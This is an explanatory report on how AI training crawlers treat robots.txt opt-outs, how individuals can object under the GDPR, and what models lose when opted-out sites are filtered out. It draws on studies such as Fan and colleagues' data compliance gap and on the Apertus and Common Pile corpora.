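The clearest evidence on training crawlers comes from *Somesite I Used To Crawl* by Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), who later updated the paper with six months of server logs. They set up two small websites, one that barred all crawlers with a single rule and another that barred AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted between September 2024 and March 2025.

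| Crawler | Operator | Main purpose | Operator publishes the crawler's IP addresses | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Training | Yes | Obeyed |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Training | No | Obeyed |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta | Training | Yes | Obeyed |
| CCBot | Common Crawl | Public archive, used for training | Yes | Obeyed |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | Training | No | Read robots.txt and ignored it |
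| Amazonbot | Amazon | Search | Yes | Obeyed |
| Applebot | Apple | Search | Yes | Obeyed |
| OAI-SearchBot | OpenAI | Search | Yes | Obeyed |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Assistant | Yes | Visited once without reading robots.txt |

Four of the five crawlers that collect training data obeyed. Another 12 crawlers on the researchers' list never visited, so the test could not show whether they would obey.

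The column on IP addresses matters because any program can call itself GPTBot. If the operator publishes its crawler's addresses, researchers can compare them with the server's log. For the other crawlers, Liu and colleagues searched for reports of the same crawler coming from nearby addresses. This check is weaker, so the result for Bytespider is less certain than the one for GPTBot. The result for ClaudeBot is more certain than Bytespider's, even though Anthropic didn't publish addresses either, because an impostor would have little reason to obey.

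A log also can't show which company sent a crawler that poses as an ordinary browser. The test therefore shows only that most of the crawlers that identified themselves obeyed, not that most AI companies did. Among web bots in general, compliance falls as the rules get stricter, and a ban on the whole site is the strictest rule.

### Assistants obey less often

In November 2024, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Meta's assistant to open pages on the test sites. Both read robots.txt first and stayed out. The researchers then tried apps from ChatGPT's store that fetch pages through other companies' crawlers. Of 23 such crawlers, one obeyed and 20 never requested the file. Of the remaining two, one usually skipped the file and one failed to fetch it properly because of a programming error.

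OpenAI's assistant crawler, ChatGPT-User, has since become less compliant. Cui, Zha and colleagues report in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, presented in October 2025, that it opened pages disallowed by robots.txt on a server they ran, although OpenAI had said in its documentation that the crawler would honour the file. OpenAI now says that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to this crawler, because a person starts each visit.

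*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants again between September and November 2026. The researchers put a different label in the web addresses they gave each service, so they could recognise its requests whatever name it used. The labels helped them identify requests from xAI's fetcher, which identified itself as an ordinary browser, sent a median of six requests per question and used more than a thousand networks. Apparently, neither OpenAI's fetcher nor xAI's requested robots.txt. Anthropic's fetcher had read the file within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests.

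The test sites allowed every crawler, so no fetcher broke a rule. But a fetcher that never requests robots.txt can't detect a site's objection unless its operator gets the rules some other way. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies, estimates that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that robots.txt disallowed, according to the trade site PPC Land.

These visits mostly affect a chatbot's answers and leave the model's weights unchanged. However, Liu and colleagues point out that a fetched page could end up in training data if the company later trains on its users' conversations. Meta used the same crawler names for training and for its assistant, so a site owner couldn't tell from the log why a page was fetched.

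### Stored copies and search engines

In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced text without relying on the name a crawler gives. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies and showed each visitor different details. Google's crawler might be shown that a woman came from New York, and another visitor that she came from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later said New York, its information had probably come through Google. The researchers required at least two matching details before they linked a chatbot to a crawler.

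Two months later, the researchers questioned 22 chatbots, and 18 repeated details from the sites. Ten of the 18 returned details that the researchers had shown only to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave, and several of the ten had no public connection to the search engine whose crawler had seen the details. Six returned details shown to visitors that looked like ordinary browsers.

The researchers then took ten of the sites offline and barred all bots from the other ten. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots still returned content from both groups. Only Duck.ai, DuckDuckGo's chatbot, stopped for both. Seiden and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove anyone ignored the new rules, since crawlers had copied the pages while the sites were still open.

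The experiment was too short to show what the companies train on. Training data can also come from stored copies and through intermediaries.

### How refused text gets in when crawlers obey

Suppose Common Crawl copied the newspaper's article about the vet Ingrid Maas in 2022, and the newspaper blocked its crawler, CCBot, in 2024. No crawler has violated the block, but a developer who downloads the 2022 archive still gets the article and has to delete it to respect the objection, as Apertus's developers did with such pages.

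A change to a site's robots.txt applies to new visits after a short delay. OpenAI says its search systems need about 24 hours to adjust, according to PPC Land.

Many sites also admit Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, while barring others. In the five countries Lawenda studied, between 18% (Hungary) and 53% (Poland) of the sites that bar AI crawlers by name also bar CCBot. Between 20% and 42% name only one company's crawlers. Cui and colleagues found 5,880 cases in which a site's rules for an AI company's own crawler conflicted with its rules for CCBot. If the newspaper bars GPTBot and admits CCBot, OpenAI can obey the ban and still get the article from Common Crawl's archive. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) calls robots.txt "a leaky solution" because it only stops direct scraping. Site owners also can't bar a crawler they don't know about without barring all crawlers.

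A finished dataset usually doesn't record site owners' objections. Cui and colleagues found that FineWeb, which comes from Common Crawl's archive, includes pages from sites that explicitly restrict AI training. To find those restrictions, a developer who downloads it would have to look up each site again. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) did this for the 50 largest domains in a collection of images and captions. Because large domains spread their files over many subdomains, this took 96,436 requests for robots.txt, of which 81,273 returned a non-empty file. The check is easy to automate, but it shows only the current rules, which may differ from those in place when someone copied the image.

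Some sites block crawlers through their servers without stating the objection in robots.txt. Liu and colleagues tested the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024 and found 1,433 whose servers refused requests made under two of Anthropic's crawler names. Only 35 of these sites also had explicit rules against those crawlers in robots.txt. The others are better protected against new visits than if they relied on robots.txt alone, because their servers enforce the refusal. But a developer who filters an old archive by robots.txt may keep their pages, since the file contains no explicit objection to that crawler.

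Cui and colleagues also tested whether models memorised text from sites that restrict AI crawlers. Of 2,622 sentences, closed models reproduced 382 (15%) and open models 93 (4%). They count this as evidence that the developers didn't respect the sites' wishes. It's much weaker evidence that a crawler broke the rules, because the sentences could have come from an earlier visit, from Common Crawl or from another site that copied them.

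### Refusals that a server log can't test

Some opt-outs let the crawler in and restrict only what the company may do with the text. Google, for example, lets sites refuse AI training by barring "Google-Extended" in robots.txt. Because no crawler has that name, Googlebot still fetches the pages for search, and Google is supposed to keep them out of training. Apple does the same with "Applebot-Extended". Site owners therefore cannot tell from their server logs whether a company honors the opt-out.

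The same problem affects Shoptet's line, which allows search but not training. On Lawenda's lists, such signals make up 81% of Czech opt-outs and 75% of Slovak ones. The experiments with test sites used ordinary bans on entry, so they can't show whether developers respect these newer signals.

A site that wants certainty could block Googlebot, but it would disappear from Google's search results. Even blocking only AI crawlers may reduce traffic. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that did so lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. Many sites therefore have a reason to use the kind of refusal that nobody outside Google can check.

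### How one person objects

To object under Article 21 of the GDPR, Ingrid Maas must find out which developers might have the article, then write to each with her reasons. She might explain that a former client has harassed her and that the article names the street where she worked.

The developer normally has one month to respond to an objection, which it can extend by two months if the request is complex. While the developer considers whether its grounds override those of the person objecting, that person can ask it to restrict its use of the data to little more than storage. If the objection succeeds, the person can have the data erased.

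The developer may ask Ingrid Maas for more information if it has reasonable doubts about who she is. A copy of her passport would confirm her name, but not show which pages are about her. Under the GDPR, a controller that doesn't need to identify people for its own purposes doesn't have to collect extra data just to answer them. Article 12(2) allows it to refuse an objection if it can show that it can't identify the person. In practice, she should send the addresses of the pages she knows about.

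Even then, the developer may struggle to find the rest. Suppose its corpus has 400 pages containing the name "Ingrid Maas", and 30 of them are about the vet. Deleting all 400 would remove 370 pages about other women, who might be happy to appear. If the developer deletes only the pages that also contain the word "vet", it might remove 24 of the 30 and miss six that mention her at a choir concert or a council meeting. Neither search would find a page that calls her "Mrs Maas from the animal clinic", although people in her village would recognise her from it.

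Platforms can honor objections from their own users more easily than scrapers can. When someone objects through a Facebook account, Meta knows which posts came from that account and can leave them out. But it has the same difficulty as a scraper with posts that other people wrote about the objector.

To exclude her from the next crawl, the developer also has to keep a list with her name and perhaps her profession and the addresses of the pages. This list is itself personal data that the developer must protect.

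Her objection also doesn't automatically reach everyone who has a copy of her data. If a controller erases the data, Article 19 requires it to tell those it passed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. But the publisher of a dataset that anyone can download may not know who has downloaded it.

### What outsiders can check

The newspaper can check its server logs, but Ingrid Maas has no access to them. She could ask a chatbot about herself, but the answer would be hard to interpret. If the chatbot gives her correct age, it may have looked up the article when she asked. If it doesn't, it may still have been trained on the article, because models don't memorise most of their training data.

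The AI Act gives outsiders another source of information, because Article 53(1)(d) requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's July 2025 template, providers list the names of their crawlers, the period in which the crawlers collected data, and the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies may list 5% of the domains or 1,000, whichever is fewer.

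A publisher can use such a list of scraped domains to check whether a developer kept its promise to respect crawler bans. If the publisher's site barred the developer's crawler for the whole collection period but still appears on the list, that suggests the crawler ignored the ban. The listing is inconclusive if the publisher added the ban partway through, because the crawler may have copied the pages before then.

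The summary is much less useful to someone named on a page. Ingrid Maas might find the newspaper's domain on the list, but the template doesn't require individual page addresses, so she couldn't tell whether the developer had used the article about her. A blog with little text probably won't be listed. The template also doesn't require the developer to report how many people objected or how much text it removed as a result.

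Copyright policies reveal even less, because the AI Act requires developers to have them but not to publish them. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt, and the code encourages them to publish a summary of their policy. As Lawenda notes, the code states that following it doesn't amount to complying with EU copyright law, and it allows other valid ways to refuse.

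The Commission opened a consultation in December 2025 on an official list of the signals developers should look for, but it had not published the list by October 2026. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a protocol for consent and payment, argues that robots.txt and most of the newer files are declarations with "nothing behind them". An agreed list would make it harder for a developer to say that it had missed a refusal, but outsiders would still need a way to see what the developer did with the text.

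## What models lose when opted-out sites are removed

If a developer deletes the pages of every site that has opted out, how much knowledge the model loses depends on what those pages contained and how much of it other pages repeat. Researchers can measure this loss by training one model with those pages and one without, keeping everything else the same, and giving both the same tests. Fan and colleagues published such a comparison in 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated it directly, though other teams have run related experiments.

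### The data compliance gap

Fan and colleagues call the difference between the two models the data compliance gap. For any one test, the formula is:

*data compliance gap = score of the model trained on all pages − score of the model trained without opted-out pages*

If the unfiltered model answers 60% of the questions correctly and the filtered model 57%, the gap is 3 points. A negative gap means the filtered model did better. The gap depends on the test, the model's design and size, and the amount of training text, so no single number applies to all models.

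Training both models from scratch measures the gap exactly, but every variation needs a full training run. A method that takes less computation starts from one model trained only on permitted pages. The researchers continue training one copy on permitted pages and another on the same pages with some opted-out pages mixed in. As they do, they gradually lower the learning rate, which controls how far each batch of text shifts the weights. The difference between the copies approximates the gap and suggests what a developer could gain by licensing the missing pages late in training.

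Fan and colleagues used models with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their training data came from FineWeb-Edu, an English dataset of educational web pages. They removed any site whose robots.txt in January 2025 barred all crawlers or any of 11 AI-related ones, which eliminated 8% of the tokens. They then trained each model on 100 billion tokens.

The filtered corpus still held about 4.5 trillion tokens, 45 times as many as each model was trained on, so the filtered model trained on as much text as the unfiltered one. The experiment therefore measures the effect of changing the mix of pages and can't show what happens when a developer runs short of text.

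### General knowledge hardly changes

The researchers also trained a third model to see what would happen if news publishers opted out together. They took a list of 1,158 news publishers and removed any still in the filtered corpus, which eliminated about another 4% of the tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for all three models.

| Test | Task | Score from guessing | All pages | Opted-out sites removed | Listed news sites also removed |
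|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | About 25 | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | About 25 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 20 | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| OpenBookQA | Applying basic science facts | 25 | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 25 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| PIQA | Practical physical tasks | 50 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.6 |
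| Social IQA | People's motives and reactions | 33 | 40.4 | 41.5 | 40.5 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 25 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| LAMBADA | Predicting a passage's last word | Near 0 | 34.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 |
| Winogrande | Working out whom or what a sentence refers to | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Average | | | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |

On average, the filtered model did 0.3 points better than the unfiltered one. That lead comes entirely from Winogrande, where the filtered model scored 5.3 points higher. Deleting newspapers and medical sites is unlikely to teach a model what pronouns refer to, so this is probably noise. Without Winogrande, the unfiltered model leads by 0.3 points, 41.4 to 41.1. (The average of 42.6 for the model without news also looks like a slip, since the scores in that column average 42.75.)

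Each column in the table describes a single model. Two models trained on the same pages would score slightly differently because training involves some randomness, and the table doesn't show by how much. A true gap of half a point in either direction would fit these results.

Some of the tests could hardly have shown a loss. All three models scored within a point of guessing on CommonsenseQA, so they had little room to get worse. ARC-Easy and PIQA are more informative because the models clearly can do them, and the filtered model lost 0.9 and 0.5 points on them, respectively. The results are good evidence that a small English model doesn't lose much general knowledge, but they can't rule out a small loss.

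### Tables, false claims and medicine

Losses appeared in narrower tests. Fan and colleagues used Pinocchio, a collection of several kinds of factual questions, and the filtered model did noticeably worse on two kinds. One tests facts from tables, lists and databases, and the other tests claims that people have altered to mislead language models. The researchers suspect that tables and lists are especially common on the science and biomedical sites that opted out, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims.

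The researchers found no loss on the Pinocchio benchmark's questions about political claims or facts that change over time, even after removing the listed news sites from the training data. Newspapers should help most with these questions, but the researchers think the model learned the same facts from republished articles and other sources.

To find out which missing sites mattered, the researchers used the method that needs less computing. They sorted the opted-out sites that had lost the most pages into news (such as the BBC), medicine (such as WebMD and the JAMA Network), and mathematics and science (such as Stack Exchange). They then added one group at a time back into the data for the last stretch of training. This stretch was 10 billion tokens for a model already trained on 90 billion, and 100 billion tokens for one already trained on 1.6 trillion.

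The table shows the results on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers, and on Pinocchio's questions about public health and science.

| Pages used in the last stretch | PubMedQA, 100 billion tokens in total | PubMedQA, 1.7 trillion | Health and science questions, 100 billion | Health and science questions, 1.7 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted pages only | 57.4 | 61.4 | 41.5 | 44.5 |
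| With news sites | 57.2 | 61.2 | 41.3 | 44.7 |
| With medical sites | 57.0 | 63.0 | 42.1 | 46.9 |
| With maths and science sites | 56.6 | 61.6 | 41.6 | 45.6 |

After 1.7 trillion tokens, returning the medical sites raised the PubMedQA score by 1.6 points and the health and science score by 2.4. Fan and colleagues call medicine the only one of the three fields with a consistent signal. That slightly overstates the consistency, because the medical sites had not helped on PubMedQA in the shorter run. PubMedQA's standard test set has 500 questions, so 1.6 points is eight questions. A medical loss is plausible and is the best supported of the losses by subject, but its size is uncertain.

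The comparison with news is also uneven, because the medical sites held about 10 billion tokens and the news sites about 1 billion. The researchers returned each group in its natural proportion, so by my calculation medical pages made up about 0.2% of the text in the last stretch of training and news pages about 0.02%. So little news was unlikely to affect the scores. The model trained from scratch without the listed news sites is better evidence that news matters little to these scores.

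It isn't clear whether such losses shrink as training continues. The researchers say the gap on Pinocchio as a whole became less prominent with longer training. But on its health and science questions, the benefit of adding the medical sites back grew from 0.6 to 2.4 points.

### What the models remembered of the New York Times

The New York Times blocks AI crawlers. To test what models retain from a publisher that has opted out, Fan and colleagues sampled 12,800 of its articles from the unfiltered corpus. They gave each model the opening of an article and measured the longest stretch of the model's continuation that matched the original word for word. They also wrote 1,000 questions in which the model had to pick an article's real continuation from four versions, and another 1,000 about facts in the articles.

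With openings of 256 tokens, the filtered model's longest match was 8% shorter on average than the unfiltered model's. The filtered model picked the real continuation 48.6% of the time, compared with 50.6% for the unfiltered model, and answered 27.5% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 28.9%. Filtering therefore reduced word-for-word recall, which publishers and regulators want to limit, but also factual knowledge, which users may want to keep.

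The filtered model answered 14 fewer factual questions correctly per 1,000, and both models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. More training on permitted pages more than made up for the loss. After 1.7 trillion tokens, a model that had never trained on the opted-out pages answered 30.2% correctly, better than the unfiltered model did after 100 billion. Adding the news sites back for the last stretch of training didn't help, and that model scored 30.1%.

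Copies on other sites are one reason the losses are so small. Removing opted-out sites reduced the share of documents that had a run of 50 words in common with a New York Times article from 0.354% to 0.267%, so about three quarters of the overlap remained. For example, the filtered corpus still contained an article about a quantum computing laboratory that a personal blog had republished in full.

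For the news site Medical Xpress, about nine tenths of the overlap remained. The site had republished much of that text, including a Stanford press release and an Associated Press story that other sites also carried. When a site like this opts out, most of its text is still available elsewhere.

Stack Exchange, where people answer each other's technical questions, is probably harder to replace. About two thirds of its overlap remained, but mostly because its users quote other sources. One match was a verse of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which also appears on Wikiquote. Most of the answers that users wrote themselves were not republished.

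These counts include only word-for-word copies. A model can also learn the facts from another newspaper's article that describes the same event in different words, so the counts probably underestimate how widely available the facts are.

### What the comparison leaves out

FineWeb-Edu comes from Common Crawl, so even the unfiltered model lacked pages that sites published after blocking Common Crawl's crawler. The experiment therefore measures only the loss of those sites' older pages, and the true gap may be larger, especially for recent events.

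There are signs that Common Crawl lost a lot of news in this way. For *Infini-News*, Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) processed Common Crawl's separate news archive, which holds 1.36 billion articles. The archive took in 18.1 million articles in November 2022, its busiest month, but the numbers of articles and sites both fell from 2023. They say the decline may be connected to publishers blocking the crawler, but they don't claim to have shown this.

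FineWeb-Edu also contains only English pages that an automatic grader rated as educational. These filters had removed most chatty posts, local gossip and dialect before the robots.txt opt-outs were applied. The experiment therefore can't test Meta's claim that models need Europeans' public posts to understand regional languages and humour.

Fan and colleagues call the small size of their models a key limitation. Larger models memorise more readily, and in the New York Times test the longest match rose from 19.5 for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 31.0 for one with 7 billion. A large model may therefore lose more when sites are excluded, in both useful facts and memorised passages. Small models also reason too poorly for the researchers to test whether losing the mathematics sites matters, so they could test only recall of science facts.

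The filter is also only a rough match for what the law may require. It removed sites that barred only one company's crawler, which the EDPB may not count as clear opposition, and it missed objections that sites express in other ways. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, by the news industry standards body IPTC, recommends 13 techniques for opting out, including plain-language statements and blocking crawlers at the firewall. The filter did not target patient forums, children's message boards, phone numbers or the data of individuals who object, so the experiment doesn't show what models would lose under most of the measures in the legitimate-interest test.

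Opt-outs have also changed since January 2025, so the gap may have too. Fan and colleagues have published lists of more than 487,000 English-language and 333,000 multilingual domains that restrict AI crawlers, and other teams can use these lists to repeat the filtering. But publishers may change their minds. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that about 75% of top publishers had blocked AI crawlers at some point since mid-2023, but some lifted their blocks in 2024, perhaps because blocking had reduced their traffic.

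### Why it matters which 8% goes

An 8% cut to training data can be harmless or very damaging, depending on what is removed. Oji, Braun and colleagues showed this in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), using models of 572 million parameters. They took copies of a model trained on English and trained them further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, with different sentences removed for each copy. They tested each copy in Persian on 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, with five similar answers to choose from.

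| Sentences removed from the Persian text | Share of tokens removed | Correct answers in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.6% |
| Random sentences that mention none of the subjects or answers | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| Sentences that mention a subject together with its answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| All sentences that mention a subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |

Removing random sentences did not change the model's score, but removing a similar amount of text about the tested subjects lowered it by 14 points. That was most of the possible drop, since a model that had never trained on Persian scored 26.0%. When the researchers removed only the sentences that mentioned a subject together with its answer, the model still learned many of the facts, probably from neighbouring sentences.

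Website opt-outs fall between these cases because they are not random, but they don't remove every mention of a subject. For a fact that appears on thousands of sites, such as the capital of France, losing 8% of the web should have almost no effect. If only three specialist publishers describe a rare disease and all three opt out, the result will be closer to the last row, though scores on a general test would hardly change.

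English pages were also a poor substitute for the missing Persian ones. When a model's training data contained no Persian sentence about a subject, the model could answer in Persian only 39.9% of the questions it got right in English. For subjects from the Persian-speaking world, which English pages rarely mention, this fell to 25.0%. Knowledge may transfer better between languages that share an alphabet, but Oji and colleagues did not test this. If transfer from English to Czech is similarly weak, opt-outs by Czech sites could remove local facts that a model won't recover from English pages.

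### When text is scarce

A model can lose more when the missing text makes up a large part of the available text, as a Norwegian project shows. The government had asked for evidence to inform a compensation scheme for authors. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without books and newspapers controlled by publishers. Including those texts raised scores on a set of Norwegian tests by an average of 6.73%.

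The researchers then gave the model trained without the publishers' texts a little more training on one kind of text at a time. Newspapers raised its scores by 6.37% and nonfiction books by 3.22%, while fiction lowered them by 1.40%. Some of the newspaper gain may come from the extra training itself, because the comparison model had none. But the fiction model also had extra training and got worse, so the kind of text mattered.

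Newspapers made a much bigger difference in the Norwegian experiment than in the English one, probably because Norwegian text is scarcer. The Norwegian corpus had 40 billion words without the publishers' texts and 82 billion with them, though part of the increase was foreign-language text that the team added to keep the languages in proportion. Training on the smaller corpus meant repeating it about three times, while the English models had far more text than their training required. Some of the Norwegian newspapers were also behind paywalls, where crawlers could not have copied them. The result therefore shows how much publishers' text helps a model in a small language, but an opt-out on the open web would usually remove much less text.

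The benefit nearly disappeared when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. They suggest that Mistral had already been trained on so much text that more added little, or that its undisclosed training data included similar material. If the second explanation is right, a developer who builds on someone else's model may avoid the loss from opt-outs only because the earlier developer didn't honour them.

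Scarcity may also change which text is worth keeping as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five versions of it cleaned by standard filters. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the cleaned versions. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the uncleaned sample if trained on it for long enough. They even learned something from pages whose words the researchers had shuffled.

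These filters remove between half and 98% of the text, because it is low quality and not because a site objects. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that text is dispensable because a small model did just as well without it. This applies mainly to developers with more computing power than text. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for Common Crawl's whole archive of 240 trillion tokens, skipping the filters would help only at around 10^30 calculations, far more than any current training run uses.

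Developers have since built larger models without opted-out text, including Apertus, from EPFL and its partners. The training data for the Polish model *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) also excludes sources that object through page tags or terms of service. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) goes further and uses only public-domain and openly licensed text. The scores of such models show what developers can achieve with permitted text, but calculating a data compliance gap would also require training the same models with the missing pages put back.

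## Models built under these limits

Apertus shows what a full-size model can do when its developers apply several legal limits at once. EPFL, ETH Zürich and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained both on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as Fan and colleagues used for their main comparison. At the launch, EPFL said the developers had taken account of Swiss data protection and copyright law and the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act.

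### Filtering the pages

The Apertus team, from EPFL and its partners, started with web crawls from 2013 to 2024. They ranked websites by how much text each contributed to two large web datasets, took the top million English domains and the top million non-English ones, and downloaded the robots.txt files they could still reach in January 2025. If a file barred AI crawlers, they deleted the blocked pages from every crawl. They estimate that this removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages.

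The missing pages did not shorten the training run. The developers had about 8.6 trillion tokens available for the 70B model's first 5 trillion, so at that stage the missing pages changed the mix of text but not the amount.

The filter keeps a site unless the team has a robots.txt file showing that it opted out. A village newspaper with too few pages to make the top million domains could therefore bar every AI crawler and still end up in the corpus. When the team applied the same list to a set of web pages with images for a later version, deleting the sites known to have opted out removed about 2% of the set. About 96% of the set came from sites that weren't on the list, so the team had no robots.txt files to check for them. Coverage is probably much better for text, because the team chose the domains by how much text they supplied.

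Next, pattern filters replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders. The developers did not filter mathematical text and code, because these contain many strings that only look like personal data. The filters would change nothing in the article about Ingrid Maas, leaving in her name, age and street, as well as her colleague's phone number, which the EDPB wants filters to catch.

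To filter toxic text, the team trained a classifier for each of nine languages, including Dutch, and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language. The percentage was the same however much abuse a language's web pages contained. The team did not apply the filter to code, mathematics, or datasets that other filters had already narrowed to educational pages.

### Training against verbatim recall

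The last safeguard works during training. Training normally adjusts the model's weights for every token in a passage, but Apertus's developers used a version of the goldfish loss, a rule that skips about one token in 50. A formula applied to the 50 preceding tokens determines whether each token is skipped, so the same tokens are skipped in every identical copy of a passage. The model never trains on those tokens, however often it trains on the passage. When it later continues the passage, it has to guess them and tends to drift away from the original.

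To test how much text Apertus reproduces from its training data, the team planted passages from old books in that data, some once and others up to 128 times. They then gave the model the start of each passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the original, from 0 to 1. With ordinary sampling, the 70B model scored 0.175 on passages it had never trained on and 0.180 on those it had trained on 128 times. Researchers can't run the same test on other models, because nobody planted the passages in their training data. The result shows that Apertus reproduces very little of this text, but not how much less it reproduces than its competitors.

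The method failed on some famous works. Of 10,672 planted passages, 22 scored 0.7 or more, and all 22 came from texts such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. These texts also appear all over the web in slightly different versions. A different line break is enough to change the formula's result, so the gaps fall in different places in each version, and the model can learn the whole passage by combining versions. The same could happen with a news story that a dozen sister sites lay out differently.

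The goldfish loss protects publishers' text better than it protects people's personal details. It is meant to stop a model from memorising passages longer than about 50 tokens, but Ingrid Maas's age and street take up only a few. The loss skips some tokens during training, and a model can learn a detail that short from the tokens in between.

### How Apertus scores

The fairest comparisons are with other fully open models, whose developers publish their data and training methods as well as the weights. The OLMo family, from the American institute Ai2, is one example. Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, release the weights but not the training data.

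The first 8B Apertus model scored 61.6% on MMLU, the exam-style test that Fan and colleagues also used, compared with 60.5% for OLMo 2 7B and 63.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. On INCLUDE, which tests regional knowledge in 44 languages, Apertus scored 54.8%, OLMo 33.8% and Llama 48.8%. The 70B Apertus model did less well for its size, scoring 65.2% on MMLU compared with 75.9% for Llama 3.1 70B.

After further training as assistants, both Apertus models were weak in mathematics and coding. The 8B model averaged 44.2% on tests of these skills, compared with 60.0% for Llama 3.1 8B.

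For version 1.5, released in July 2026, the developers trained the existing 8B model on another 4 trillion tokens and the 70B model on another 2 trillion, and added images and sound. The table shows average scores that EPFL and its partners report for models of about this size before assistant training.

| Type of test | Apertus 1.0 8B | Apertus 1.5 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Marin 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
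|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language understanding | 66.9 | 66.6 | 61.9 | 67.1 | 68.6 | 69.6 |
| Factual knowledge | 43.8 | 43.5 | 42.6 | 42.9 | 42.1 | 60.1 |
| Reasoning, mathematics and code | 34.0 | 53.1 | 54.8 | 43.4 | 45.5 | 71.9 |
| Several languages | 50.3 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 47.5 | 48.3 |

The first three models after Apertus 1.0 are fully open, and all three are about 17 points behind Qwen3.5 on factual knowledge, so the gap can't be due to something that only Apertus's developers did. The 19-point rise in reasoning, mathematics and code came after the team gave mathematics and code a larger share of the last main stage of training while keeping its opt-out rules. This suggests that missing websites were not the main reason for the earlier weakness.

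The larger model, Apertus 1.5 70B, still scores lower on factual knowledge, averaging 47.3% against 51.5% for OLMo 3, which has fewer than half as many parameters. Apertus leads on the multilingual tests, 52.3% to 46.4%.

### Objections that arrive after the first version

The report on version 1.5 states that if a site opts out this year, the team also excludes its pages from earlier crawls. However, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which the AI Act requires, reports that the team reused its robots.txt list from January 2025, even though the new training data runs to April 2026. A publisher that first blocked AI crawlers in the summer of 2025 would not be on the list.

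A newer list would not have solved the whole problem, because version 1.5 starts from the weights of version 1.0 and may keep what the older model learned from pages whose owners have since objected.

The same applies to individuals. According to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the smaller model's download page, the developers try to handle deletion requests by updating their data filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year. They offer no output filter in the meantime, and they urge users to download the new weights every six months. If Ingrid Maas asked for deletion, her details could remain in every copy already downloaded, and in the next release too if the developers again continued from old weights. Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that version 2.0 is due in 2027. Training that version from scratch on newly filtered data would deal with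 both kinds of objection more thoroughly.

Outsiders can at least examine most of this because the team lists its training datasets, which are openly available. The official summary is less complete. *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, gives the summary a C for transparency, mainly because it states that the developers used crawlers but gives no details about them.

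### Openly licensed text only

Apertus's developers use a web page unless they know that its owner objects. The Common Pile, a 2025 corpus, includes a text only if it is in the public domain or its copyright holder has already allowed anyone to use, change and share it. This excludes texts under licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation.

The corpus draws on 30 sources, including scientific papers, patents, court decisions, British parliamentary debates, old books, software, Wikipedia and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos. Ordinary web pages were the hardest to include. The team searched 52 Common Crawl archives for pages with an open licence, but a licence notice may cover only one photograph on a page, so they checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept only those where all the content was openly licensed. They also rejected whole collections because the people who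 shared them might have attached licences to other people's work.

Several teams have built corpora along these lines. The table follows the comparison in *The Common Pile v0.1*, whose team has an interest in making its own corpus look good.

| Corpus | Text | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 7.6 terabytes | 30 sources, with more English than Common Corpus |
| Common Corpus | 7.4 terabytes | More languages, but incomplete licence records for individual documents |
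| KL3M | 3 terabytes | Almost entirely government documents, because it excludes licences that require others to share adaptations on the same terms |
| Open License Corpus | 0.85 terabytes | 12 sources, one of which has no open licence |

*Common Corpus* (2025) had public backing, including support from the French Ministry of Culture for part of the work. It covers more languages than the Common Pile, so it is more relevant to a Dutch or Czech chatbot.

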